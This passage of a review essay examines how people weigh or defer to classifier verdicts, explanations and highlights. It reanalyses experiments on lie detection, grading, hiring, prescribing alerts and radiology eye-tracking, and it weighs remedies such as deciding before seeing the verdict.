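Loconte and colleagues subtracted the detector's rating from each participant's and found that the difference grew as the detector became more confident, most of all when it classified someone as lying. They conclude that people are averse to confident accusations. They offer two explanations: people overrate their own ability to spot lies, and they hesitate to call anyone a liar.

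A simpler account produces much the same pattern. Suppose a participant treats every verdict alike, following the rule

human = b + w × machine

where w is the weight she gives the detector and b is a fixed lean towards believing people. Take a w of 0.56 and a b of 7. If the detector shows −5, her rating is about +4, a difference of 9 points. If it shows −45, her rating is about −18, a difference of 27. She has become much more inclined to think the statement a lie, and yet by the measure of difference she has "rejected" the confident accusation three times as strongly. Anyone who gives a rating less than full weight will move further from it as it becomes more extreme. The lean towards belief then makes the difference bigger for accusations than for clearances.

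We can check this by fitting a straight line for each detector to the average differences that Loconte and colleagues report, using the midpoint of each confidence band. This gives w = 0.56 for the accurate detector and w = 0.37 for the inaccurate one, with b ≈ 7 for both.

| Detector's rating | 89% detector: people's average | Line | 54% detector: people's average | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −45 | −19 | −18 | −6 | −9 |
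| −34.5 | −9 | −12 | −7 | −6 |
| −24.5 | −10 | −7 | −3 | −2 |
| −14.5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 14.5 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 24.5 | 21 | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| 34.5 | 26 | 26 | 22 | 20 |
| 45 | 30 | 32 | 22 | 24 |

The line is never more than 4.4 points off. People's averages fall as accusations become more confident, with small exceptions, so on the whole confident accusations persuaded them more than hesitant ones. The best evidence for an aversion is in the top row, where the inaccurate detector's most confident accusations persuaded people slightly less than its next most confident ones. But that is one cell out of ten, and the three-way interaction behind the finer claims was no longer significant when Loconte and colleagues put back the 120 participants they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

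They also analysed the size of the differences regardless of direction. Between the least and most confident verdicts, it grew by 13 points for accusations and by less than 2 for clearances. Most of this asymmetry comes from the constant lean rather than a special reaction to accusations. The line, together with the scatter in people's ratings, implies growth of about 13 points for accusations and 4 or 5 for clearances.

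The word "incorrectly" in the title also needs some care. Because the researchers assigned the levels of confidence at random, a verdict of −45 was no more often right than one of −5, and people would not have become less accurate by discounting confident verdicts more heavily than hesitant ones. With the accurate detector, they erred by discounting all its verdicts too much. If we read the scale as a probability, someone going purely by the stated accuracy would rate every cleared statement +39 and every accused one −39, a gap of 78 points. With the 54% detector, the gap should be 8. The actual gaps, averaged over all levels of confidence, were about 29 and 20. So people gave the accurate detector too little weight and the nearly useless one too much, as Meyer and Kuchar describe.

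A constant weight and lean can't explain why the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, which would not change if every participant adjusted the detector's scores in the same linear way. The drop must come from variation between participants or between statements. Some of it presumably came from participants' own judgments of the statements, which in this field are usually close to guesswork. It is therefore unlikely that most participants were simply copying the detector.

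### Wrong verdicts and professional reviewers

Students and online volunteers have little at stake in an imaginary factory. Some experiments have shown a classifier's verdicts to people whose current or future job is to judge the kind of case it classifies.

In one experiment, more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the university's account of a paper in the journal PNAS Nexus (June 2026), reports that teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both groups. They corrected overly harsh grades less often when the grade was attributed to AI, which widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%. Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those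 confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

This design isolates one cue well, because the work and the grade are identical and only the source differs. The label clearly had an effect, but the teachers did not go by it alone, because they treated harsh and generous grades differently. They combined it with something else, perhaps an idea that strictness is a sign of competence, which is one researcher's explanation.

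This result may be consistent with the lie-detection experiments, where people softened a machine's accusations, because the comparisons are different. Loconte and colleagues measured how far people departed from the machine's judgment, while the Greek experiment measured whether they departed less from a machine's judgment than from a colleague's. A teacher could be lenient towards students in general and still be less willing to correct a harsh grade if she thinks an AI gave it.

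*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested an AI's verdict against a rival cue, the prestige of the journal. Its 977 participants, who ranged from graduate students to professionals, screened abstracts for a systematic review, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question and first discard the irrelevant ones. Some participants saw AI recommendations to include abstracts, some saw AI disapprovals, and some saw no AI input. Each person also saw some abstracts with the name of a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one, and some with none.

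The AI's recommendation shifted decisions strongly and consistently in all three groups tested. The journal's name mattered little, except that people included more irrelevant abstracts when the journal was prestigious. Both cues take a second to read, so ease of reading can't explain why one mattered more. A likelier reason is that the AI's recommendation is about whether the abstract is relevant, whereas the journal's prestige has little to do with that. The finding shows that the AI's recommendation can outweigh a weak cue, but not that it outweighs the abstract itself.

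Specialists who decide how secret a document is have a job closer to claims review, since they compare the text with a written guide and assign a level of classification. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, such specialists judged snippets of documents with and without a program's suggestions. Correct suggestions made them more accurate than working without the program, and wrong ones made them less accurate. They were more confident when they followed a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one.

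A reviewer who weighed several cues would show that confidence too, so it does not establish blind following. If the snippet itself looked secret to her and the program agreed, she would have two reasons for the same wrong answer and would feel surer of it than when she disregarded the program and had reasons on both sides. Response times are slightly better evidence of blind following. Wrong suggestions did not slow these specialists down, although people who notice a conflict between a text and a suggestion usually need time to resolve it. An office cannot use its reviewers' confidence to find the cases where the classifier misled them.

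*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Participants first identified a target on their own, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. This made it possible to distinguish people who deferred to the advice from those who already agreed with it. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

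Kahn and her colleagues suggest that military education may be the cause but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a little course credit, and those who volunteered may be more careful than the rest. The cadets, who were young and had training in AI, did better, whereas the young and technologically confident Greek teachers did worse, so being comfortable with technology apparently doesn't replace learning when to doubt it.

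### Followed, weighed or a mixture

In most of these experiments, people on average give some weight to both the verdict and the evidence. As before, this average could arise because each person weighs both, or because some people follow the verdict and others ignore it.

When the 89% detector was most confident that a statement was a lie, the mean rating was about −19 and the median was about −25. The mean was higher because some people gave ratings far over on the truthful side. The standard deviation was 26 points, which is large on a 100-point scale. This suggests that most participants stayed fairly near the detector's verdict, while a minority departed from it sharply. Some people could have been more willing to follow the detector than others, or some statements could have sounded false and others true.

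Clearer evidence of verdict followers comes from participants excluded from a study. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 36 students each judge 1,200 times whether a shape was a circle or an ellipse, with two seconds for each judgment. On some trials an aid suggested an answer, which was right 82% of the time in one session and 50% in another. When the 82% aid was wrong, four students got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the four weren't engaging with the task and excluded them.

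It was reasonable to exclude the four students who mostly went along with wrong advice on hard cases, if the aim was to study how people process two sources of information. But those four, one in nine of the students, are the most relevant to whether reviewers rely on a single cue, and a claims office could not drop such people from its results. The 32 who remained were slower when the aid was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that they took in both the advice and the shape.

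Circumstances can also lead people who would otherwise weigh a verdict against other cues to follow it instead. In an older study that Meyer and Kuchar describe, people listened for a faint sound while a light indicated whether it was likely. They generally gave the light too little weight, but when it was highly valid, they seemed to listen less carefully and rely on it more, even though the sound alone was still better evidence. In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues discuss, people who chose to see a lie detector's verdict were more likely to follow its accusations than people who had no choice about seeing it. People who choose to see a verdict may already intend to rely on it.

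Most people in these experiments seem to weigh the classifier's verdict against their own judgment rather than rely on the verdict alone. They weigh the two badly, mostly by trusting their own judgment too much. A minority seem to follow only the verdict, particularly on hard cases.

These experiments probably understate how common it is to follow the classifier's verdict. Nearly all the participants had the evidence in front of them, as a rectangle, a shape or a short text, and could look at it with little or no effort. In the investment games, people moved towards a single cue when further cues cost more or when they had to hurry. A claims officer who can read the verdict in two seconds but needs half an hour to read the file would have to spend far more time checking the evidence than any of these participants did. However, this is an inference from experiments without a classifier, and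 it has not yet been tested in experiments with one.

Nobody seems to have fitted take-the-best or any other one-cue rule directly to people's decisions to overrule a classifier. Douer and Meyer's data might allow a first attempt, because their inspectors each made 50 scored decisions with each machine and the length of every rectangle is known. Participants in the lie-detection experiments made only five or ten judgements each, far too few to show which rule anyone was using. Suppose the light is red but the rectangle is so short that the item is almost certainly intact. A weigher would nearly always overrule the light. The switcher in the table above would overrule it only about 28% of the time, when she was going by the rectangle, and the slipper would overrule it 10% of the time, as with any other item. Each person would have seen few such rectangles in 50 trials, so a proper test would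 need to show them more often.

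## Experiments in which the screen highlights a feature or gives a reason

A reviewer may see a reason for the classifier's verdict, such as a coloured word, a bar chart or a paragraph of text, along with the verdict itself and sometimes a confidence score. Designers hope that she will use the reason to spot the classifier's mistakes. But a coloured word is also a very noticeable cue, and she might base her decision on it without reading anything else.

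### How a highlight gets onto the screen

The usual method, feature attribution, gives each feature of a case a number showing how far it moved the classifier's score up or down. If the classifier is a weighted sum, that number is the weight multiplied by the feature's value. For more complicated classifiers, programs such as LIME make many slightly altered copies of the case, record how the score changes, and fit a weighted sum that approximates the classifier only for cases close to the original. The screen then colours or ranks the features with the largest numbers.

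Suppose the 58-year-old man applies to a hypothetical office that, unlike DWP, shows its staff an explanation. The office's classifier adds up contributions to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of fraud.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value for every request | −3.6 |
| Bank account opened last month | +1.1 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | +0.7 |
| Asks for £600 | −0.2 |
| Total | −2.0 |

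Log-odds of −2.0 correspond to his score of 0.12, which is above the threshold of 0.08. Without the new account his score would be 0.04, and without the contribution from his age it would be 0.06, so the classifier flagged him only because both raised his score. A screen that colours just the largest contribution would highlight the account but not his age.

The +1.1 describes the classifier. It doesn't show that a new account is good evidence of fraud, either in general or in this case. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, use an earlier distinction between how a model uses features and how a person ought to decide the case. An attribution covers only how the model uses features, so to catch a mistake, the reviewer has to bring her own knowledge of how to decide the case.

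The coloured bank account could therefore affect her in two ways. She might decline the request because of it instead of searching further. Or it might direct her search to the reason he changed banks, and she might find the letter about his divorce. If she then discounts the account, his score drops to 0.04 and the flag is no longer justified.

### The same advice with different words coloured

In Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl's *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), 600 people each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning 5p for every correct answer. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, and one group saw only those. A second group also saw coloured words from a classifier that used job-related vocabulary, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". A third group also saw coloured words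 from a classifier that used vocabulary linked to gender, such as "husband" and "dance". Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six errors matched the stereotype that professors are men and teachers are women.

Participants' accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences could be due to chance. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57.1%. Participants overruled many recommendations, but they were nearly as likely to reverse a correct one as a wrong one.

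Participants overruled the classifier 4.5 percentage points more often with gendered words than with job-related ones, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas. Gallaga attributes the difference to suspicion of gender bias. That explanation is plausible because participants rated the classifier less fair with gendered words (2.5 out of 5, against 3.5), and those who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. But participants gave the ratings after finishing the task, so some may have judged the classifier unfair because they had already disagreed with it often.

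The extra overruling spread the errors more evenly between women and men but didn't reduce them. Without highlights, participants mistook women professors for teachers 41% of the time and men professors for teachers 22% of the time. Highlighting gendered words shrank this 19-point gap to about 10, because participants overruled "teacher" more often for women, whether or not the woman was a teacher. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. So participants mainly used the highlights as evidence about the classifier, and adjusted their trust in it without getting better at reading the biographies. We can't tell from this how many cues anyone used on a given biography.

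### Biased features that people went on using

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the biased feature is harder to recognise. Their 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The classifier used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's college for others. College is a proxy for gender when some colleges admit only women. The classifier predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

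People who saw the chart were more likely than those who did not to notice the unfairness when the feature was gender, but not when it was the college. They approved fewer women in both versions, even though more of them noticed the unfairness in the gender version. Their accuracy also went up, because Goyal and colleagues had built the data so that women repaid less often. Gender was a valid cue in this experiment, though lenders may not lawfully use it.

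Halfway through, participants learned that the classifier had favoured men, and some of those in the college version also learned which colleges were women's colleges. Participants with the chart then approved more women, but their decisions did not differ reliably from those of people who had received neither chart nor warning. The warning seems to have roughly cancelled the chart's effect.

The reasons participants wrote down for some decisions are more informative about cues. Many wrote that they were ignoring gender, but others kept counting it. One person who knew about the bias still agreed that a woman would repay late, because she seemed to have "more negatives than positives" on the chart. Goyal and colleagues point out that without the biased feature the positives would have outweighed the negatives. Another participant wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a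 good reason to".

The first of these people compared all the bars, so they were not following a one-cue rule. Their method was closer to tallying or a weighted sum, but every bar came from the classifier, so adding them up again could only reproduce its verdict. The second person came closer to relying on the verdict alone. Goyal and colleagues give these cases as examples and don't count them, so we don't know how common either habit was.

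Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people grant or deny parole in three ways: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart, shown beside every decision, that warned of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers gave each criminal history to both male and female and both Black and white candidates, so sex and ethnicity carried no information about reoffending. People showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than when they decided alone.

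That comparison combines the chart with the advice, and the advice was balanced, so following it might have made people fairer on its own. The improvement over the same kind of advice without a chart was marginal. The chart's figures also came from a random number generator, so they can't have helped anyone judge which recommendations to doubt, though they may have reminded people to be careful about ethnicity.

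### Reading the colours instead of the text

Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. Each participant judged 16 cases without the classifier's verdict and then the same 16 with it. For eight cases in the second round, participants also saw a feature display, either bars or the ten most influential words in colour. For the other eight, they saw two similar past cases, with the classifier's verdict and the true answer for each.

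Adding up the counts for both tasks gives the following numbers of correct decisions.

| | Classifier right (130 decisions) | Classifier wrong (78 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, on the cases later shown with features | 95 | 31 |
| With the feature display | 114 | 16 |
| Alone, on the cases later shown with past cases | 88 | 38 |
| With past cases | 114 | 34 |

People did equally well with both displays when the classifier was right. When it was wrong, people with the feature display got about half as many cases right as they had alone, while people with past cases did almost as well as they had alone. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge explanations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which sorts earlier experiments by their results, also notes that where explanations seemed to help, they may only have persuaded people to trust the AI blindly, which works as long as the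 AI is usually right.

However, everyone in this experiment saw an explanation with the verdict. The feature display may therefore have misled people, or it may have done no harm while the past cases protected people from a wrong verdict.

Participants' remarks help to separate the effect of the classifier's verdict from that of the highlighted features. In 18 decisions, people with the feature display switched from their own right answer to the classifier's wrong one. In eight of these, they said they had no strong view and deferred. In four, they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the coloured words meant nothing to them, but followed the verdict anyway. In the other six, they went along because they found the explanation convincing. So the verdict probably misled people more than the features did.

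Some participants described using the highlights in place of the text. One would "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more, and another complained that the colours made them "think less". Someone else decided that a person earned over $50,000 purely because of a 55-hour working week. But others looked beyond the highlights. One noticed that the classifier had picked up "university" but missed "adjunct", which the participant thought counted against "professor". Chen, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that having to think aloud may have made people more careful than usual.

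If the problem is that the highlighted words matter to the classifier but not to the question, a designer could highlight only the words that people consider relevant. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a task where people judged whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers asked people which words mattered in a small sample of reviews, trained a second program to predict such choices, and used it to filter the highlights. Two experiments, with 118 and 161 people, found evidence that the filtered highlights improved decisions and made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Part of the benefit seems to have come from letting people give their own input, which also increased their workload.

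The filter may have helped because words that bear on the question can be evidence against a wrong verdict. It could mislead reviewers elsewhere. If a hiring classifier relied on "husband", a filter for relevance would hide the word that should worry the reviewer. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only sensible job-related words were the least inclined to overrule the classifier.

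### Features that the reviewer can correct

Reviewers can also use a list of features as a list of things to check. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a type of classifier that first detects a few features with ordinary names, called concepts, and then computes its verdict from a weighted sum of them. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In another, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, with concepts such as "striped chest". The screen showed all six concepts as boxes, blue if the classifier had detected them and grey if not. One group could also switch a box on or off and see whether the verdict changed. The classifier was right on eight of each person's ten items.

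| Share of correct answers | No help | Verdict only | Verdict and concepts | Concepts that people could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Across all items, the concepts did not reliably improve on the verdict alone in either study. On the emails that the classifier got wrong, though, people who saw the fixed boxes were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

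The corrections are better evidence of what people examined. With the sparrows, people changed 33% of the concepts the classifier had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For emails the figures were 22% and 9%. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 1.2 for sparrows and 0.6 for emails. To tell wrong concepts from right ones, people have to compare a box with the bird's chest, because they can't do it from the verdict or the boxes alone.

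Answers about sparrows were right 88% of the time when people had corrected something and 79% when they hadn't. About a third of the people who could make corrections never made any. Leaving them out raises the group's accuracy to 86%, reliably better than the 79% for people who saw only the verdict. This partly compares diligent people with everybody, since the researchers could not remove the less diligent from the verdict-only group in the same way. Bogani and colleagues answer that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, so diligence can't be the whole explanation. This is some evidence, but diligence may help more with checking a bird's chest than with judging whether an email sounds urgent. The researchers had also selected photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, and few benefit files would be as clear.

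### Written reasons and what the reviewer already knows

Large language models can supply a reason in prose. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people decide which job candidates a firm would hire, advised by a language model. Each candidate was rated from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, which had weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 in the right answer. The model never saw personality fit. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates but did for the next 20, and they knew that the model lacked it. They made their own decision before each recommendation and could then revise it.

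| Reasoning on the screen | Agreement, first 20 candidates | Agreement, next 20 | Gain in accuracy from the third rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the model's reasoning agreed with it more often, whether the text was short or long, and they benefited less from the rating that only they had. The title's "crowds out" is rather strong, since the group with the longest reasoning kept more than four fifths of the gain. Part of the shortfall may also come from how the researchers measured the gain, which was accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20. Seeing the reasoning had modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, and a higher starting point leaves a smaller gain even if people end up just as accurate.

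Still, the extra agreement in the second half is hard to justify, because the reasoning could not make up for the missing rating. It can't have come from skipping the evidence either, because participants had already made a decision using the three numbers in front of them. If the reasoning misled them, it did so by changing how much weight they gave the adviser, which resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. The experiment is therefore evidence about agreement, not about how many cues participants used. Chen, Gao and Liang could come closer to measuring that number, because they know every rating and both of each person's decisions. If the weight on personality fit dropped to zero between the two decisions for some people and stayed the same for others, "crowding out" would be the right term for the first group.

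### Replacing the search or directing it

Only three of these experiments show much about which cues people used: the one in which people thought aloud, the loan experiment with written reasons, and the one with concepts that people could correct. The others measured agreement, accuracy or fairness, which can be the same whether a reviewer weighs a highlight along with other cues or relies on it alone.

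On this evidence, highlights replace reading for some people. It is less clear that highlights make people rely on a single cue, because the person who relied on the 55-hour week might have done so without the bars on the screen. When people with the feature display switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one, they usually did not find the explanation convincing.

The sparrow experiment shows that a display can direct people's attention to evidence, at least when it names something they can check at a glance. But an attribution or a list of concepts covers only what the classifier took into account. It can help a reviewer catch a misreading, such as a striped chest the classifier failed to detect, but it can't point her to information the classifier never received, such as the personality rating or the letter from the man's bank. She may find that letter while checking the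 coloured bank account, because both concern the same thing. If the fact that clears him concerned something the screen didn't colour, the highlight would give her no reason to look for it.

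## What reviewers look at, and trials of procedures meant to change it

A reviewer who reads only the coloured words can reach the same decision as one who reads the whole file, so some researchers have counted the steps people take before deciding, logged the pages they open or tracked their eyes. Others have tested ways of making people look further, such as delaying the classifier's verdict, warning about errors or bringing in a second person.

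### Searching less and deciding better

A shorter search is not always a bad sign. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people played 26 rounds of a ship game. In each round, one of six other ships was hostile and either chased the player's ship or copied its movements. Every ship also moved at random about a quarter of the time, so players had to make several moves and watch how the others responded to find the hostile one. They could stop after any number of moves from five to 35. In 16 rounds, an aid highlighted the most likely suspect from the sixth move on, updating its choice after every move.

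Players averaged 15.85 moves with the aid and 20.01 without it. They were right 75% of the time with the aid, about 25 percentage points more than without it. An office would want a classifier to bring similar improvements in speed and accuracy.

We can't tell from the number of moves which cues the players used. A player who relied only on the highlight still had a reason to keep moving, because the aid became more accurate with every move, approaching 94% after about 24 moves in simulations. Players who made more moves were more accurate with or without the aid, but in the aided rounds some of that extra accuracy could have come from waiting for a better highlight.

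Players chose the aid's ship in 87% of rounds, and in 71% of the rounds where the aid was wrong. The aid was right in 87% of rounds. By these figures, players overruled it in about 13 rounds out of 100, and it had been right in about nine of those. So players did use something besides the highlight, but they were usually wrong when they overruled the aid.

Players also seem to have kept searching less after the aid was gone. In the last two rounds, without it, they made about 17 moves and were less accurate than in the opening rounds, before they had seen it. Two rounds are limited evidence, but reviewers may likewise keep looking less after an office switches off a classifier.

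### Opening the right page

The ship game showed everything on one screen. The hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues is closer to claims work because participants had to click to see the evidence. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The dashboard's first screen rated every applicant, and clicking a name opened that person's background. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings, rating two applicants too high and one too low. Participants could discover the errors only by opening the background pages.

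Students who clicked more, opened more background pages and spent longer on them chose more of the right applicants. The strongest correlation for the first job was 0.49, with the number of detailed background pages opened, and for the second it was 0.36, with the number of background overviews opened. Opening transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot correlated less with good choices (0.18 and 0.22), which makes sense because the transcripts didn't contain the errors. However, the correlations don't prove that reading improved anyone's choices, because careful students may both read more and judge better.

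On the first screen, half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single score spent less time on that screen, but they opened about as many further pages as the others and chose equally well.

Reviewers can open the right page and still make the wrong decision, as an experiment on prescribing shows. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. Students prescribed it in 49% of cases without any alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, students prescribed the dangerous drug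 78% of the time and withheld the safe one 64% of the time.

The software also contained a drug handbook. Students knew the alerts could be wrong and that they should trust the handbook if the two disagreed. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, examined which entries they opened. In cases where students used the handbook, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with wrong ones. Checking the handbook less did no harm when the alerts were correct, since students made far fewer errors. When the alerts were wrong, students who didn't open the relevant entry were more likely to make errors.

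Of the students who opened the entry contradicting a false alert, 46% still withheld the safe drug. They may have read the entry carelessly, or understood it and deferred to the alert, which would be the strong form of automation bias. The log doesn't show which. Some students clearly did use the handbook, because they gave it as their reason for overriding a false alert. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information".

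Some of these failures would happen without the machine. When the alerts missed the dangerous drug, 46% of students prescribed it despite having opened the entry that should have stopped them, but 35% did the same when there were no alerts. These students had the evidence in front of them but didn't see what it meant for the patient. A claims officer could likewise open the letter from the man's bank and fail to connect it with the new account.

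### Where radiologists' eyes go

A radiologist can have a whole image on the screen and look at only part of it, so eye trackers record information that clicks miss. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, compared radiologists reading mammograms with and without AI support. The study had 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half with confirmed cancer, according to Iversen (2025), *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time*. With the AI, the radiologists found more cancers and took no longer. They looked longer at the areas with cancer and covered less of the breast.

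That narrower search is a risk when the AI points to the wrong place or to none. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which the AI missed cancers. The median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, and their eyes rested on these images less often and for less time. Extra marks also slowed readers, who spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

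AI marks don't always make reviewers search less of an image. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected tumours, and again at least two weeks later without them. The researchers set the boxes to be right on 80% of the films. On the 96 films where a box correctly marked a tumour, the radiologists' eyes reached the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box. But they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs.

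All three radiologists read the films with boxes first, so they may have been quicker the second time just because they were used to the task. The differences between the three are more informative. The table gives the number of films each one judged correctly, calculated from the published rates, and the median share of the lungs their gaze covered on the 96 films. In each pair, the figure with boxes comes first.

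| Radiologist | Boxes right (144 films) | Boxes wrong (36 films) | All 180 films | Lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 / 112 | 28 / 26 | 143 / 138 | 86% / 68% |
| 2 | 142 / 110 | 4 / 23 | 146 / 133 | 53% / 47% |
| 3 | 124 / 107 | 23 / 23 | 147 / 130 | 74% / 62% |

Radiologist 2 came very close to following the boxes alone. When the boxes were wrong, this reader got four of 36 films right, compared with 23 when reading the same films without boxes. A manager who checked only total accuracy would have seen nothing unusual, because all three readers scored about the same with boxes. Gaze data would not have settled the question either. Radiologist 2 looked at the smallest share of the lungs, but this was also true without boxes, and the share rose slightly with them. The reliance is visible in the results on films with wrong boxes, and an office can include such cases in its routine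 checks without an eye tracker.

### Judging before the verdict appears

One remedy is to make reviewers think before they can accept a verdict. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such procedures, called cognitive forcing, with 199 people. Participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. The procedures made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing a suggestion with an explanation did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, and those who like mental effort benefited more.

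A reviewer who has to record her own answer before seeing the classifier's verdict needs some other basis for it, and the office gets a second cue that the classifier didn't influence. A 30-second wait doesn't ensure this, because she may not spend it examining the case. Even when she answers first, she could still base her answer on the payslip alone.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict still use that verdict poorly. *Beyond AI advice* pools over 41,000 decisions from ten data sets, on topics ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people's own answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Treating these as a hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% gives a d′ of about 0.4, which means people could barely tell good advice from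 bad.

On average, AI advice made people about five points more accurate than working alone when it was right and about five points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so advice improved accuracy overall. But people mostly kept their first answer, whether they or the AI were right. This stubbornness helps a reviewer who would otherwise follow every flag, but it makes a reviewer working with a very good classifier less accurate than they could be.

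Making a decision before seeing an AI's recommendation doesn't fully protect people from its influence. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants decided before they saw the language model's recommendation, but the model's written reasoning still increased their agreement with that recommendation.

The extra effort of deciding first depends on what reviewers were doing before. If they were already reading each file, it adds little more than recording an answer. If they were accepting verdicts in two seconds, it adds the whole reading time, which the office assumed they were already spending. A lighter version would show the AI's opinion only on request. When the mammogram study came out, RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes the journal, said that Gommers and her team were comparing this with showing the opinion immediately.

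### Warnings, bonuses and attitudes

One simple procedure is to tell reviewers to be careful. Kupfer and colleagues warned one group of participants that similar systems had made errors and told them it was essential to check all the relevant information. Another group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group got only basic instructions.

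For the first job, people who had read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed background pages, compared with eight in the control group. For the second, the reliable increase was in time spent on the chatbot transcripts, which was 32 seconds compared with 15. They did not choose better applicants. Out of five correct choices, they averaged 4.39 for both jobs, while the control group averaged 4.10 and 4.46. They rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. The notice about responsibility had no reliable effect on checking or on choices.

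The scores were so high that they left little room for improvement, so a harder task might show a benefit. But the transcripts also suggest that a general warning may do little, because this one gave people a reason to spend more time without telling them where the errors were likely to be. One planted error arose because the dashboard didn't recognise an academic title. A warning about unrecognised titles would have given participants a new cue to check.

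Researchers disagree about how well older attempts worked. Kupfer and colleagues cite process-control experiments in which people who had encountered faults during training relied less on the system afterwards. Lyell and colleagues judged in 2017 that exposure to failures, training about automation bias and prompts to verify all had little success.

In a much larger experiment, early errors had no effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, though the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. Each person checked ten tables. People whose first three suggestions were all wrong judged the other seven no differently from people whose first three were all right.

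Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth. This had no meaningful effect either. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so a bigger reward might have worked. Or people may already have been trying but lacked the skill.

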